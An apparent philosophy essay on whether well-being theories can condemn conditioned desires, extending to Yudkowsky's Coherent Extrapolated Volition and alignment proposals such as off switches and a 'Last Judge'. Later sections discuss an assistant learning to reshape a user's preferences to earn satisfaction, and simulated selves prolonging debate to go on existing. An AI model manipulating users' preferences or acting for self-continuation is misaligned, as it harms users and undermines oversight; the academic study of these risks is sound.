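A theory could instead allow only changes that make a person's present desires more coherent. *The Desire Machine* objects that a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and that Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other wishes. It also points out that coherence could at most show that you shouldn't enter the machine, not that you would be worse off inside, where more of your desires are satisfied.

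St. Jules has a better answer, a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy existing preferences but not to create new ones and satisfy them. It is modelled on a view in population ethics that the philosopher Jan Narveson described as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On the simplest version, only Arneson's present desires count. If he would satisfy none of them after taking the pill, refusing it scores 264 and taking it scores 0, so he should refuse.

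Another version also counts future desires that a person will have whatever he chooses. A young man who doesn't care about his old age can therefore be wrong to save nothing, since he will want money then whether or not he saves. Arneson's desire for television doesn't count in this way because it will exist only if he takes the pill.

This view protects Arneson without ranking television below philosophy. It also explains why we would be sad if he swallowed the pill by accident, since he would have frustrated the desires he had that morning. But by the afternoon he would want only television and the rest, so an antidote would be bad for him. Similarly, the view gives Martin a reason to keep Bridget out of the community at thirty-nine and to leave her there at forty-one.

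The view is least helpful when conditioning starts early. When Bridget was a baby, nearly all of her future adult desires depended on how her parents raised her. Because the view is neutral about creating satisfied desires, it gives little reason against raising her to be a contented servant instead of a geologist. Some versions count the frustration of new desires as bad without counting their satisfaction as good. These would favour raising her as a servant, since she would have few desires and they would be satisfied.

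A theorist could give new satisfactions some weight but require a large gain before they outweigh existing attachments. With a threshold of 150, Arneson should refuse the pill, because it would gain him only 116. But a pill that made him want television twice as strongly would bring the total to 760 and easily pass the threshold. St. Jules considers a mixed view of this kind and rejects it because it still imposes too much on the person.

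### What the revulsion is about

The subjectivist can also accept that the pill is good for Arneson and explain away our revulsion. We imagine the new life while we still have our present desires, so it repels us, but it won't repel the man who lives it. Some hedonists have defended the experience machine in a similar way. Arneson thinks our revulsion counts against the pill only if some aims are objectively better than others.

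Changing what the pill makes Arneson want helps to test this. In St. Jules's version, he wants only to know more about the world, and he happily spends his days reading about science. Knowledge is on most objective lists, but many people would still hate to give up Sam and their friends for it. So part of the revulsion comes from loyalty to particular people and projects, and a preference-affecting view can explain that without saying any aims are better than others.

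Suppose a man has always wanted only television and mindless work. Someone offers him a pill that would make him love a spouse, his friends and philosophy, but would lower his lifetime total of desire satisfaction from 380 to 264. He would lose every desire he has and satisfy the new ones less fully. If we still think the pill might do him good, the reason can't be that it serves his existing aims. We seem to judge that the new aims are better, and a subjectivist who denies this has to treat our judgement as a report of what we would want for ourselves.

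Arneson is therefore right about part of the revulsion, the part that matters most for Bridget at thirty-nine. She resembles the man with the television more than she resembles Arneson. Her parents instilled her existing desires, so a theory that protects existing desires protects the results of her upbringing. To say that her life is poor for her, and not only that her parents wronged her, we seem to need a judgement about what she wants.

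### Whether information can take the place of that judgement

Idealised-preference theorists hoped to avoid the choice by asking what a person would want if she knew more, but David Enoch doubts that subjectivists can justify even that. As Sobel presents the challenge, subjectivists have a natural reason to count actual desires, because they want a person's good to fit her as she is, but doing so gives the wrong answers. Idealised desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks the only good reasons for consulting them assume that there was already a right answer to find.

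A subjectivist could defend idealising, as David Lewis did, by appealing to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires that result. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us detect them.

Sobel answers that a desire formed in ignorance is for the option as the person falsely imagines it. Informed desires are therefore better as desires, whatever they are for, and a subjectivist can give them authority without knowing what the person will want. He also denies that this makes a person's good alien to her. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice on the grounds that any new desire it produced would be somebody else's.

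This meets Enoch's challenge as a defence of adding information, but it doesn't justify excluding conditioning. After taking the pill, Arneson knows exactly what television and mindless work are like, so his desire for them is as truly for its object as his desire for philosophy was. On Sobel's account, a desire passes if accurate information either creates or sustains it, so a desire that began with a pill or a year of recitation passes as long as accurate information sustains it.

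The answer excludes conditioning that depends on a false belief, such as the belief that obedience will bring serenity when it won't. But Bridget has now lived under the rule and still wants to obey it.

A theorist might appeal to Sobel's remark that uninformed desires are not responsive to the true nature of their objects. If responsiveness requires that the person would not have cared about a different object, this is the any-content test again, and it excludes love of one's home town. If it requires only that she sees the object accurately, Bridget's desire meets the requirement.

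Enoch also puts his question to philosophers who don't idealise. He asks why Hubin counts only basic desires and why Noggle gives priority to desires that are central to a person. Anyone who discounts conditioned desires must likewise justify treating them differently from other desires. They can't use Sobel's answer, because what seems wrong with conditioned desires is their origin or their object, not how accurately they represent that object.

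### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

In 1989 Arneson himself appealed to idealised preferences, counting those a person would have if she deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with full pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces how he came to abandon this view. He first hoped that such deliberation would restore the ambitions of people who had learned from injustice to want little. He then considered a person whom injustice had damaged irreversibly. She might think clearly, know all the facts and still wholeheartedly endorse her narrow desires, and his theory would have implied that she was living a good life.

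Arneson turned to an objective-list theory, which easily explains what is wrong with the pill. A man who took it would lose love, friendship and achievement, which are good for him whether or not he still wants them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner objected that a list is not yet a theory, since a subjectivist could draw up the same one. Arneson answered that the items have a different status in each theory. If people under the right conditions stopped caring about friendship, a subjectivist would have to cross it off, whereas an objectivist would say that they were missing something. This difference matters in the case of the pill because the pill makes a man stop caring about these goods.

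An objective list can still give weight to what a person wants. Arneson allows the list to include the satisfaction of her important aims, where she ranks their importance herself. He also suggests that a life might need a certain amount of subjective satisfaction to count as good overall, however well it scores on other items. A theorist who accepts both points can say that Bridget gets some good from having what she wants, but that her life is still poor because it lacks other things.

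But someone has to decide what goes on the list. Shogenji thinks the lists in English-language philosophy look alike partly because the people who write them have similar backgrounds. He expects a Zen monk would write a very different list that strongly emphasises non-attachment. On the monk's list, the retreats that led Ola to lose her friends might count as progress.

### Goods that a person rejects

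An objective list can also include things a person doesn't care about. Many philosophers therefore accept an endorsement constraint, on which an objective good benefits a person only if she has some positive attitude towards it. Will Kymlicka argues that a person's life doesn't improve when other people direct it according to values she doesn't share.

Ronald Dworkin distinguished two views of how endorsement affects the value of a life. On the additive view, love and achievement have value in a life even without endorsement, and endorsing them adds more. On the constitutive view, which he preferred, they contribute nothing for their own sake unless the person endorses them. So on this view, other people's love doesn't improve the life of a misanthrope who thinks it is worthless. James Griffin imposed a similar condition on informed desires. If a fully informed version of you would want you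 to study quantum physics, studying it fulfils that desire, but on Griffin's view it benefits you only if you actually want to study it by the time you do.

Arneson objects that people can have very poor reasons for not endorsing something. In his example, Samantha has written an excellent poem but sees no value in it because she has unthinkingly accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory". He thinks the poem still improves her life, though less than it would if she appreciated it. In a stronger version, Samantha also loves someone who loves her in return, but her Stoic philosophy leads her to believe that attachments make a life worse. She is content, but because of other things. Arneson finds it implausible that the relationship does her no good at all. He suspects that people accept the endorsement constraint because they confuse it with the psychological observation that we usually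 get more out of things we value.

Conditioning makes the constraint harder to defend. If Bridget endorses only service, friendship, knowledge and a career can't benefit her, however much she would gain from them on Arneson's view. If service is not on the list either, nothing available to her is good for her until somebody changes what she endorses. And somebody could satisfy the constraint by using the community's methods, recitation and lack of sleep, to make her endorse friendship. A theorist could require the endorsement to be genuine, but would then need a way to distinguish it from the product of conditioning.

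*The Desire Machine* proposes a different combination of subjective and objective elements. It holds that desires, like beliefs and fears, can fit their objects or fail to. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and desire is fitting if its object is desirable. A satisfied desire contributes more to well-being the more fitting it is. Suppose that Arneson's present desires have an average fittingness of 0.9 and that the pill's desires have a fittingness of 0.5:

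> Without the pill: 264 × 0.9 ≈ 238
>
> With the pill: 380 × 0.5 = 190

He should now refuse the pill. But if the new desires had a fittingness of 0.65, the pill would score 247 and he should take it, so the result depends on how much worse television is than philosophy.

On this view, what is desirable can still vary between individuals. For example, dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. The paper therefore describes the view as only a partial departure from subjectivism. That departure still lets a theorist say that Bridget's desire to obey is a poor fit for a woman like her, provided he can defend the claim.

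### Conditional objectivism

The 2026 paper on Arneson tries to keep his objective list while giving the person a limited veto. On its proposal, called conditional objectivism, an item on the list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. She doesn't have to want it or even to approve of it. As the paper interprets the alternatives, they treat a person's attitude to friendship as follows:

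| Her attitude to friendship | Dworkin's constraint | Conditional objectivism | Arneson's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values it and wants it | It benefits her | It benefits her | It benefits her |
| She values it but has no strong desire for it | No benefit | It benefits her | It benefits her |
| She is indifferent to it | No benefit | It benefits her | It benefits her |
| She rejects it for confused reasons | No benefit | It benefits her | It benefits her |
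| She rejects it rationally | No benefit | No benefit | It benefits her |

The only disagreement with Arneson is in the last row, and the paper concedes that few people would rationally reject health or basic education. Its main example of a real difference is a state that favours the nuclear family because intimate relationships are on the list. If a woman understands the alternatives and still finds that this kind of family life has no significance for her, the paper holds that the state can't appeal to the list alone. But she has rejected only one form of intimacy, so Arneson could agree that living in a nuclear family would do her no good.

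The answer depends on which rejections are rational. The paper uses a procedural standard, on which a rejection is rational if it survives sincere reflection without factual errors, cognitive distortions or irrational psychological mechanisms. Whether the person's reasons are correct is not supposed to matter, because then the list alone would determine what is good for them. Yet the paper treats the Stoic Samantha's rejection of love as irrational on the grounds that her philosophy is mistaken. If she has reflected carefully on Stoicism, her rejection should count as rational under the procedural standard.

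A similar problem arises for Bridget at thirty-nine, who rejects a life of her own. She knows the facts, reasons consistently and has thought about it. If that is enough to make her rejection rational, such a life would not be good for her even though it is on the list. The paper could exclude her rejection because of its history, since the paper counts adaptive preferences among the irrational mechanisms. But it would then need a rule that distinguishes her upbringing from an ordinary one, and the rules philosophers have proposed either fail to do this or rely on a judgement about how people should live.

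The veto reduces how much the list can impose. Ideal-advisor theories use an improved self to work out everything that is good for a person, whereas conditional objectivism uses reflection only to check particular items. We therefore need not imagine a Bridget who has lived a thousand lives. The veto is still vulnerable to conditioning, which can produce a rejection as easily as a desire.

### Where subjectivism ends

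Whether a theorist can criticise Bridget's desires and remain a subjectivist depends partly on how subjectivism is defined. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, discusses two definitions that Sumner gave. Under the stricter one, nothing can be good for a person unless she has a positive attitude towards it. The looser one requires only that her good depends on her attitudes. Sobel points out that a theory on which her attitudes matter in some contexts but not others would be objective by the stricter definition and subjective by the looser one.

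Plant draws the line elsewhere in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025). A theory is subjective only if it lets a person decide what makes her life go well, as theories of life satisfaction and of global desires do. Other desire theories count as objectivist, because a theory that adds up satisfied desires can rate an addict's life highly even if she thinks it is going badly. But both Bridgets think their lives are going well, so a theory that is subjective in Plant's sense would endorse service before the year and obedience after it.

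Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, define subjectivism by the role it gives to warrantless attitudes. An attitude is warrantless if the value of its object does not call for it, as when someone prefers pistachio ice cream to vanilla. A subjectivist thinks that such a preference can itself make the pistachio better for her. They call their account the "Revised Euthyphronic View", after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. They argue that the choice of definition matters because it changes the force of the classic arguments for and against subjective and objective theories.

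On their definition, a theorist who says that obedience does Bridget no good because it isn't worth wanting has given up pure subjectivism. He denies that her desire can make obedience good for her when nothing about obedience warrants that desire. But he can still let people's likings determine what is good for them when they choose between flavours, hobbies or careers, and appeal to objective goods only when a life would otherwise be degraded. Conditional objectivism, by contrast, lets a person's attitudes cancel a benefit but not create one.

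A limited appeal of this kind would impose much less on people than a full account of the good life, but anyone making it has to identify degradation correctly, and Bridget at thirty-nine is a hard case. She loves her brother, looks after him skilfully and is content, so she already has several of the goods usually found on objective lists. To explain what is missing, Martin would have to add something like a sense of her own worth, or aims that are not about another person. Many people would agree with him, but some religious orders and traditional families would not, and he can't settle the disagreement by asking what Bridget would want if she knew more.

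## Does coherent extrapolated volition inherit the dilemma?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, but he didn't trust any programmer, himself included, to write down the right moral principles for it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he therefore proposed that the AI should idealise the wishes of all humanity, by working out what people would want under better conditions, and act on the result.

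His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, since he would have chosen B if he had known. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would write different programs.

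Yudkowsky calls the procedure that derives Fred's volition from his present mind "the dynamic". It plays the same role as the idealisation procedure in Railton's or Brandt's theory, but someone has to build it.

### The eight clauses

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would wish for if it were improved in four ways, subject to four conditions on how the AI combines and interprets those wishes.

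| Clause | What it adds | Distortion it should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | True beliefs, such as where the diamond is | Wants that rest on a factual mistake |
| "Thought faster" | More time and better thinking | Clumsy plans, such as an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks to reach a banana |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Our ideals for our own characters | Wants that we disown |
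| "Had grown up farther together" | Further years of contact with other people | The narrowness of someone who decides everything alone |
| "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Open options where humanity has yet to decide | Guesses that pass for our wishes |
| "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Weight for strong and settled wishes, not only for numbers | A lukewarm majority that overrides a determined minority |
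| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | A say over which of our desires count | Wants that we would not want anyone to count |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The power to rewrite or replace the procedure | The programmers' own mistakes |

Yudkowsky illustrates the third clause with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would be horrified by his earlier self, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

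This works because Fred's ideals oppose his hatred. It would not help Friedman's obedient wife, whose ideals come from her upbringing, and it would only make Bridget better at serving.

The fourth clause offers Bridget more hope. If she grew up for longer among people who cared about her whether or not she was useful, she might begin to want things for herself. But the result depends on who those people are. More years with her parents would confirm what they taught her, and a year in the community would convert her. Yudkowsky adds that some social influences may not be worth including by the standards of our own volition, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Bridget at thirty-nine could exclude the community on those grounds, but she would be just as likely to exclude anyone who encouraged her to neglect her brother.

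The seventh clause led Carlsmith to ask whether a person's own attitudes can choose the idealisation procedure. Yudkowsky saw the risk of circularity. When a reader suggested giving more weight to the wise, he replied that you can't ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because that question already needs a definition of wisdom. But you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then let that improved self define it again, and so on. The extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self". Christiano's small steps avoid circularity in the same way and have the same weakness, because a conditioned person's extrapolation starts from a conditioned self.

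None of the eight clauses discounts a desire merely because of how it arose. Yudkowsky does have the AI look into the history of Fred's hatred, but only to show that Fred's stated reason for killing Steve is a rationalisation.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and described them as ad hoc:

- *Spread* is the extent to which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, for example because they depend on chance events.
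- *Muddle* is inconsistency. Someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't, is muddled, and so is Bykvist's man who will prefer whichever marital status he lacks.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person's present self. At short distance, she would readily agree. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which the result would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

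The concept of spread is a sensible way to handle the case of Ines, who comes to prefer whichever of two lives she tries first. An AI that ran the extrapolation with the lives in each order would get two answers. Yudkowsky says that a young AI must not guess when the results are too chaotic. It should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely. Someone defining Ines's good can't avoid the question so easily.

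The same measures would make Bridget's wishes look unusually reliable. She will want the same thing tomorrow as today, whatever facts she learns and in whatever order, and her wishes do not conflict. Thorough conditioning reduces both spread and muddle, so an AI that gives more weight to clear and consistent wishes will favour people whose parents or teachers left them with no doubts.

Distance gives Bridget some protection from the community, since at thirty-nine she wouldn't readily agree to a life of obedience. But Yudkowsky identifies a medium-distance volition partly by how obvious it would seem afterwards, and obedience seems obvious to the converted Bridget. He specifies that this follows education and argument, which presumably excludes recitation and lost sleep, but somebody still has to decide what counts as education. An equally distant volition in favour of a life of her own would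 need just as much education.

He also proposed that it should be easier for distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote descendants will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Under this rule, the converted Bridget could hardly send her earlier self to the community. But before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about influence might make a faulty first design too hard to replace, and he stopped treating them as a required part of the design.

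### Finding the good without defining it

Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 compared CEV with ideal-advisor theories in the essay that supplied the film-times example. They think the main difference is that an ideal-advisor theory defines what it is for something to be good for a person, whereas CEV is a technique for finding out what is good for them. On their view, the definition must give a clear and plausible answer in every case, but the technique can sometimes be wrong, as long as it is accurate enough to lead to an AI that people would be glad to live with. One reader doubted that the definition must always give a clear answer, arguing that a good theory of what makes a heap of sand should be vague because heaps are vague, and that the same might be true of a person's good.

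A design can tolerate some error, but its instructions have to be definite. In a reply to the essay, Yudkowsky compared the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the programmer that the computer should play "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones, doesn't help. He needs a test that a computer can run, such as whether a position counts as a win, and then he can start to approximate perfect play. Brandt could say that a person should consider the facts "at an appropriate time" without being more specific. But a program would have to present particular facts to a model of Bridget in a particular order, and someone would have to choose both or write a rule for choosing them.

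Calling CEV a technique also doesn't settle what it is supposed to find. If an idealised Bridget's wants make things good for her, we still have to choose which Bridget to idealise. If those wants are only evidence of what is good for her, we would have reason to discount that evidence if her parents had tampered with it, but her extrapolated wants wouldn't show us that they had.

Mistakes would also do more harm. When a philosopher wrongly concludes that service is good for Bridget, she is no worse off. If Martin acts on a wrong conclusion, he upsets one household. The AI Yudkowsky imagined would act on its conclusion for everyone, including those who might otherwise have noticed the mistake.

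Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life we should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". This rule would stop Martin from hiring a housekeeper against Bridget's wishes. But Yudkowsky thought powerful AI needed different precautions. He would consider a genie little better than a murderer if it warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it when Fred told it to be quiet. So his AI could override a person where a friend could not. He hoped to limit this by having it give civilisation "emergency first aid" and perhaps set a few background rules, without managing individual lives.

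### A parliament of selves

CEV for humanity may require something like CEV for each person, so Muehlhauser and crazy88 tested the personal version against Sobel's objections to ideal advisors. In their proposal, which borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade. No single self has to live every life, so none needs the amnesia repair, and conflicting selves can reach a decision.

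The two authors list several remaining problems. No member will have the experience to compare all the lives open to the person. That might be unacceptable in a definition of her good but tolerable in a technique. If most of the simulated paths drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". A sufficiently accurate simulation might also be a person, to whom the programmers would have obligations.

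Readers raised other objections. One pointed out that nobody accepts a parliament as the final answer to how we should compare the well-being of different people, and asked why it should be acceptable within one person. Another doubted that the parliament's members would serve the person they came from. They might prolong the debate to go on existing, or each might argue for the life that would make the person most like itself, as the converted Bridget sincerely would.

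The parliament does not obviously resolve Sobel's worry that an advisor used to a far better existence might think the actual person better off dead. Yudkowsky replied that this contempt comes from judging every situation as a gain or loss compared with one's own. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, which makes their judgements inconsistent. The AI would have to convert these into consistent judgements about outcomes anyway, and Yudkowsky expected the contempt to disappear when it did. Another reader thought the advisor would recommend raising the person to its own level.

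Voting corrects errors only if the members don't all make the same ones. Suppose there is a fact about whether a life of her own would be good for Bridget, and eleven simulated Bridgets vote on it. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If her upbringing reduces each one's chance to 30 per cent, the majority will be right only about 8 per cent of the time, and a larger parliament will do even worse.

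Starting the simulations at different ages does not help much, since Bridget's parents began conditioning her when she was small. The AI would have to choose the childhood of any differently raised Bridget it added, and it would need a formation rule to exclude members who seem conditioned.

Yudkowsky touched on this problem when he discussed whether an advisor must experience a life to judge it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. He doesn't want that craving to count in his volition as a reason to give him heroin, and he would prefer that the experiences his future selves might have be judged by his present values. Like Sidgwick's "now", this guards against future conditioning but preserves the effects of past conditioning.

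### The forum and the church

The AI faces the first horn of the dilemma, imposing someone else's view of a good life, as soon as it has to educate people. Suppose it asks what Fred would want if he were wiser. Members of an online forum devoted to clear thinking would tell it to send him there, and his neighbours might tell it to send him to church. Both groups expect that he would thank them afterwards, and both may be right.

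Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the AI would replace Fred's beliefs with its own more accurate ones and then work out what he would decide. If Fred prays only because he expects a reward in heaven, whether he would go on praying depends on what the AI believes about heaven. But years in a church can teach Fred to value humility and the calm acceptance of death for their own sake, and years on the forum can teach him to regard death as an enemy. Choosing either education means choosing some of his values. Giving him both raises Ines's problem about which comes first.

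A cautious AI could act only on what both Freds would want. They would probably agree that nobody should starve and that humanity should survive. This is the most defensible use of CEV, because it requires only partial agreement, which Carlsmith thought might be enough for many purposes. But such an AI would do nothing about Bridget, because people who disagree about heaven also disagree about how a woman should live.

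The other horn appears when a whole society has the same conditioning. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that people's better wishes would prevail. He argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This may well be true of feuds, but wishes for dominance and submission don't cancel out if each side has learned its part. In a country where men want women to defer to them and women want to defer, everyone's wishes fit together, so a procedure that selects for coherence would preserve the subordination of women even if it removed the hatred between feuding villages.

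Some widespread attitudes of this sort would not survive extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which fewer than half the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. They regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions. A man who gets his nephew a job because others do the same may still want fair hiring for everyone, and CEV would count that wish.

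Their figures on the punishment of children are more troubling. They report UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged two to fourteen experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Many of those adults were presumably physically punished as children. Evidence about the effects of physical punishment might persuade some of them, but others may care more about obedience than about those effects.

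CEV has one advantage over the personal version: it draws on people outside Bridget's family. People who had grown up farther together would have met others whose upbringing was different. An extrapolation carried out in America in 1800 could have drawn on the abolitionists and on the enslaved people themselves. So CEV can correct conditioning that some people have escaped, if their wishes carry enough weight, but it has no contrary wishes to draw on when everyone shares the conditioning.

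Yudkowsky nevertheless wanted a collective procedure, partly because of how an individual one would treat infants. If an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes entirely from the infant's own mind, they might not include growing into an ordinary adult, because only genes and parents supply that aim. He therefore thought that other people must have some say in what a child becomes. He added that a collective procedure could later hand control to individuals, but an individual one could never hand control to the collective. This is sensible, but it gives a conditioned society a say in how it raises its next generation.

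### An off switch without a steering wheel

Yudkowsky discussed a case in which CEV could produce a plainly bad result. If only a fifth of humanity cares about being good to others, even after extrapolation, the other four-fifths might vote for a rule that lets anyone do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it.

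Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the first design as a safeguard. If he wrote down ten, he expected to get at least three wrong. He also considered what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them not to write their own doctrine into the AI and to include everyone in the extrapolation, so he thought he should do the same.

Yudkowsky did consider a safeguard called a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a refusal, the programmers could try another reasonable procedure, but he would allow only about three attempts, because programmers who went through sixteen would be choosing the answer themselves. He left open whether the finished theory would require a Last Judge.

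This is a clever compromise between the two horns. It admits a standard from outside the procedure, but only as a veto, and using the veto leaves humanity no worse off than before. Yet Yudkowsky doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might be appalled by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify us. A Last Judge could therefore reject a real improvement, just as the first self's veto would stop a woman from growing out of her devotion to her brother.

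A broad-minded judge might avoid that mistake, but she could easily make the opposite one. If the outcome preserved a form of conditioning she shared, she would see nothing wrong and approve it. Choosing her for her tolerance is also a judgement about values, though a much smaller one than writing a constitution for humanity.

### Alternatives to extrapolation

Other writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, have tried to do without a full account of what people would want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws on Sen's point about deprivation to argue that an AI serving people's preferences could be acting on evidence that reflects entrenched discrimination. He thinks even an AI that served informed preferences might need further limits.

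Gabriel therefore considers aligning AI with people's objective interests, which include health, education, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Self-worth is the good Martin needed to explain what Bridget lacks. Gabriel believes people disagree relatively little about such goods, so the imposition would be mild. But interests don't determine how to settle conflicts between people, and he finally recommends fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, though some of the people reflecting would be conditioned.

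Another approach is to give the AI a narrower job. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that information can't settle whether an AI should serve the preferences a person had before she adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment or the ones she has afterwards. They also find it unclear how anyone could put CEV into practice. They propose that the people affected negotiate the norms of a good assistant, and that a general-purpose AI follow those norms. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the person make it without pretending to know which option is better.

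This suits Bridget's case well in one respect, because an assistant could help her plan her brother's meals, and help her apply to study geology if she ever asked, without deciding which version of Bridget counts. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want it to let people's values change in acceptable ways while avoiding manipulation, which requires a way to tell acceptable change from manipulation. Kazeev and Phan object that the people negotiating the norms may hold the very values that the norms ought to exclude. In a society that raised most women as Bridget's parents raised her, the negotiators might agree that a good assistant reminds a woman of her duties.

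Kazeev and Phan would instead set a minimum standard that nobody's preferences can lower. The AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They complain that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealised humanity approved of certain kindly lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell them. Theirs would not, even if giving a patient false hope improved her recovery. Engineers can also test for this standard now, for example by comparing a model's answers with the facts, or its stated confidence with its own internal estimates.

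The floor would stop an AI from telling Bridget that women can't be geologists, but she doesn't believe that anyway. Its four requirements concern how an AI pursues an aim, and they leave most questions about which aims are worthwhile to local variation. Kazeev and Phan nonetheless expect it to keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. It is hard to see how the floor could do this alone, because a government could describe a caste system accurately, run it competently and apply its rules predictably. Kazeev and Phan would need a further judgement about equality to condemn that system.

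Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI not only to avoid harm but to support many forms of human flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing involves. Unlike CEV, their approach doesn't assume that extrapolation leads to one coherent endpoint. They warn that such an AI could become paternalistic, and distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that others define for her. But they also think an AI should consider whether a preference is appropriate before satisfying it. Bridget would authorise a system that made her a better servant. If the system complies, it continues her parents' work, and if it refuses because her aim is inappropriate, she no longer decides what her flourishing involves.

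A more radical proposal abandons the search for an aim that everyone's better self would share. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies whose members want different things still work because they have ways of resolving conflict. An AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting, as people do when they behave differently at home and in the office. This reduces the risk that one group will impose its values on the rest. But they acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. Bridget's deference, for example, may be appropriate by the standards of her village.

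Developers have to decide how their systems should behave before anyone resolves these arguments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude. Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, is the philosopher who imagined the galaxy-sized version of himself. Passages quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* place less weight on ethical theory than on acting well in particular situations. They express the hope that Claude, like most people, can be ethical without first settling difficult philosophical questions, and in a way that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible and open-minded.

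That test relies on the judgement of actual people, and drawing on many traditions limits the influence of any one society's conditioning. It helps less with attitudes that most traditions have shared, and many have shared the view that wives should defer to their husbands. Anthropic also gives safety priority over Claude's other values, mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. Like Yudkowsky's off switch, this offers some protection against bad values without requiring anyone to identify them in advance.

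An assistant also talks to the people whose values it serves, which Yudkowsky's AI would not need to do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through such conversations. An AI could therefore satisfy its users by changing what they want, and a measure of how well it satisfied their expressed preferences would not show that it had done so.

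## What if the AI that estimates people's values also changes them?

An AI assistant that someone consults every day influences her while it is still learning what she wants, whereas a philosopher who imagines an idealised Bridget has no effect on the real one. The user's approval is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant has served her well. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical feedback loop in which radiologists who trained with an AI's annotations confirm its suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations.

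*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though when she made her first request she might have been horrified by this outcome.

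Training methods of this kind usually add up rewards over a series of steps:

> Score = R<sub>θ</sub>(step 1) + R<sub>θ</sub>(step 2) + … + R<sub>θ</sub>(last step)

R assigns a number to what happens at each step, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Most methods treat θ as fixed. If the AI can change it, someone has to decide whether to judge each step by Alice's state of mind at the start, at the time of that step, or at the end.

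### Two ways to fill Owen's evenings

Suppose that Owen has just moved to a new city and uses an assistant to plan his evenings. He cares about friendship and ease. Let *f* be the weight he gives to friendship, so that 1 − *f* is the weight he gives to ease. Then:

> Value of a life = *f* × friendship + (1 − *f*) × ease

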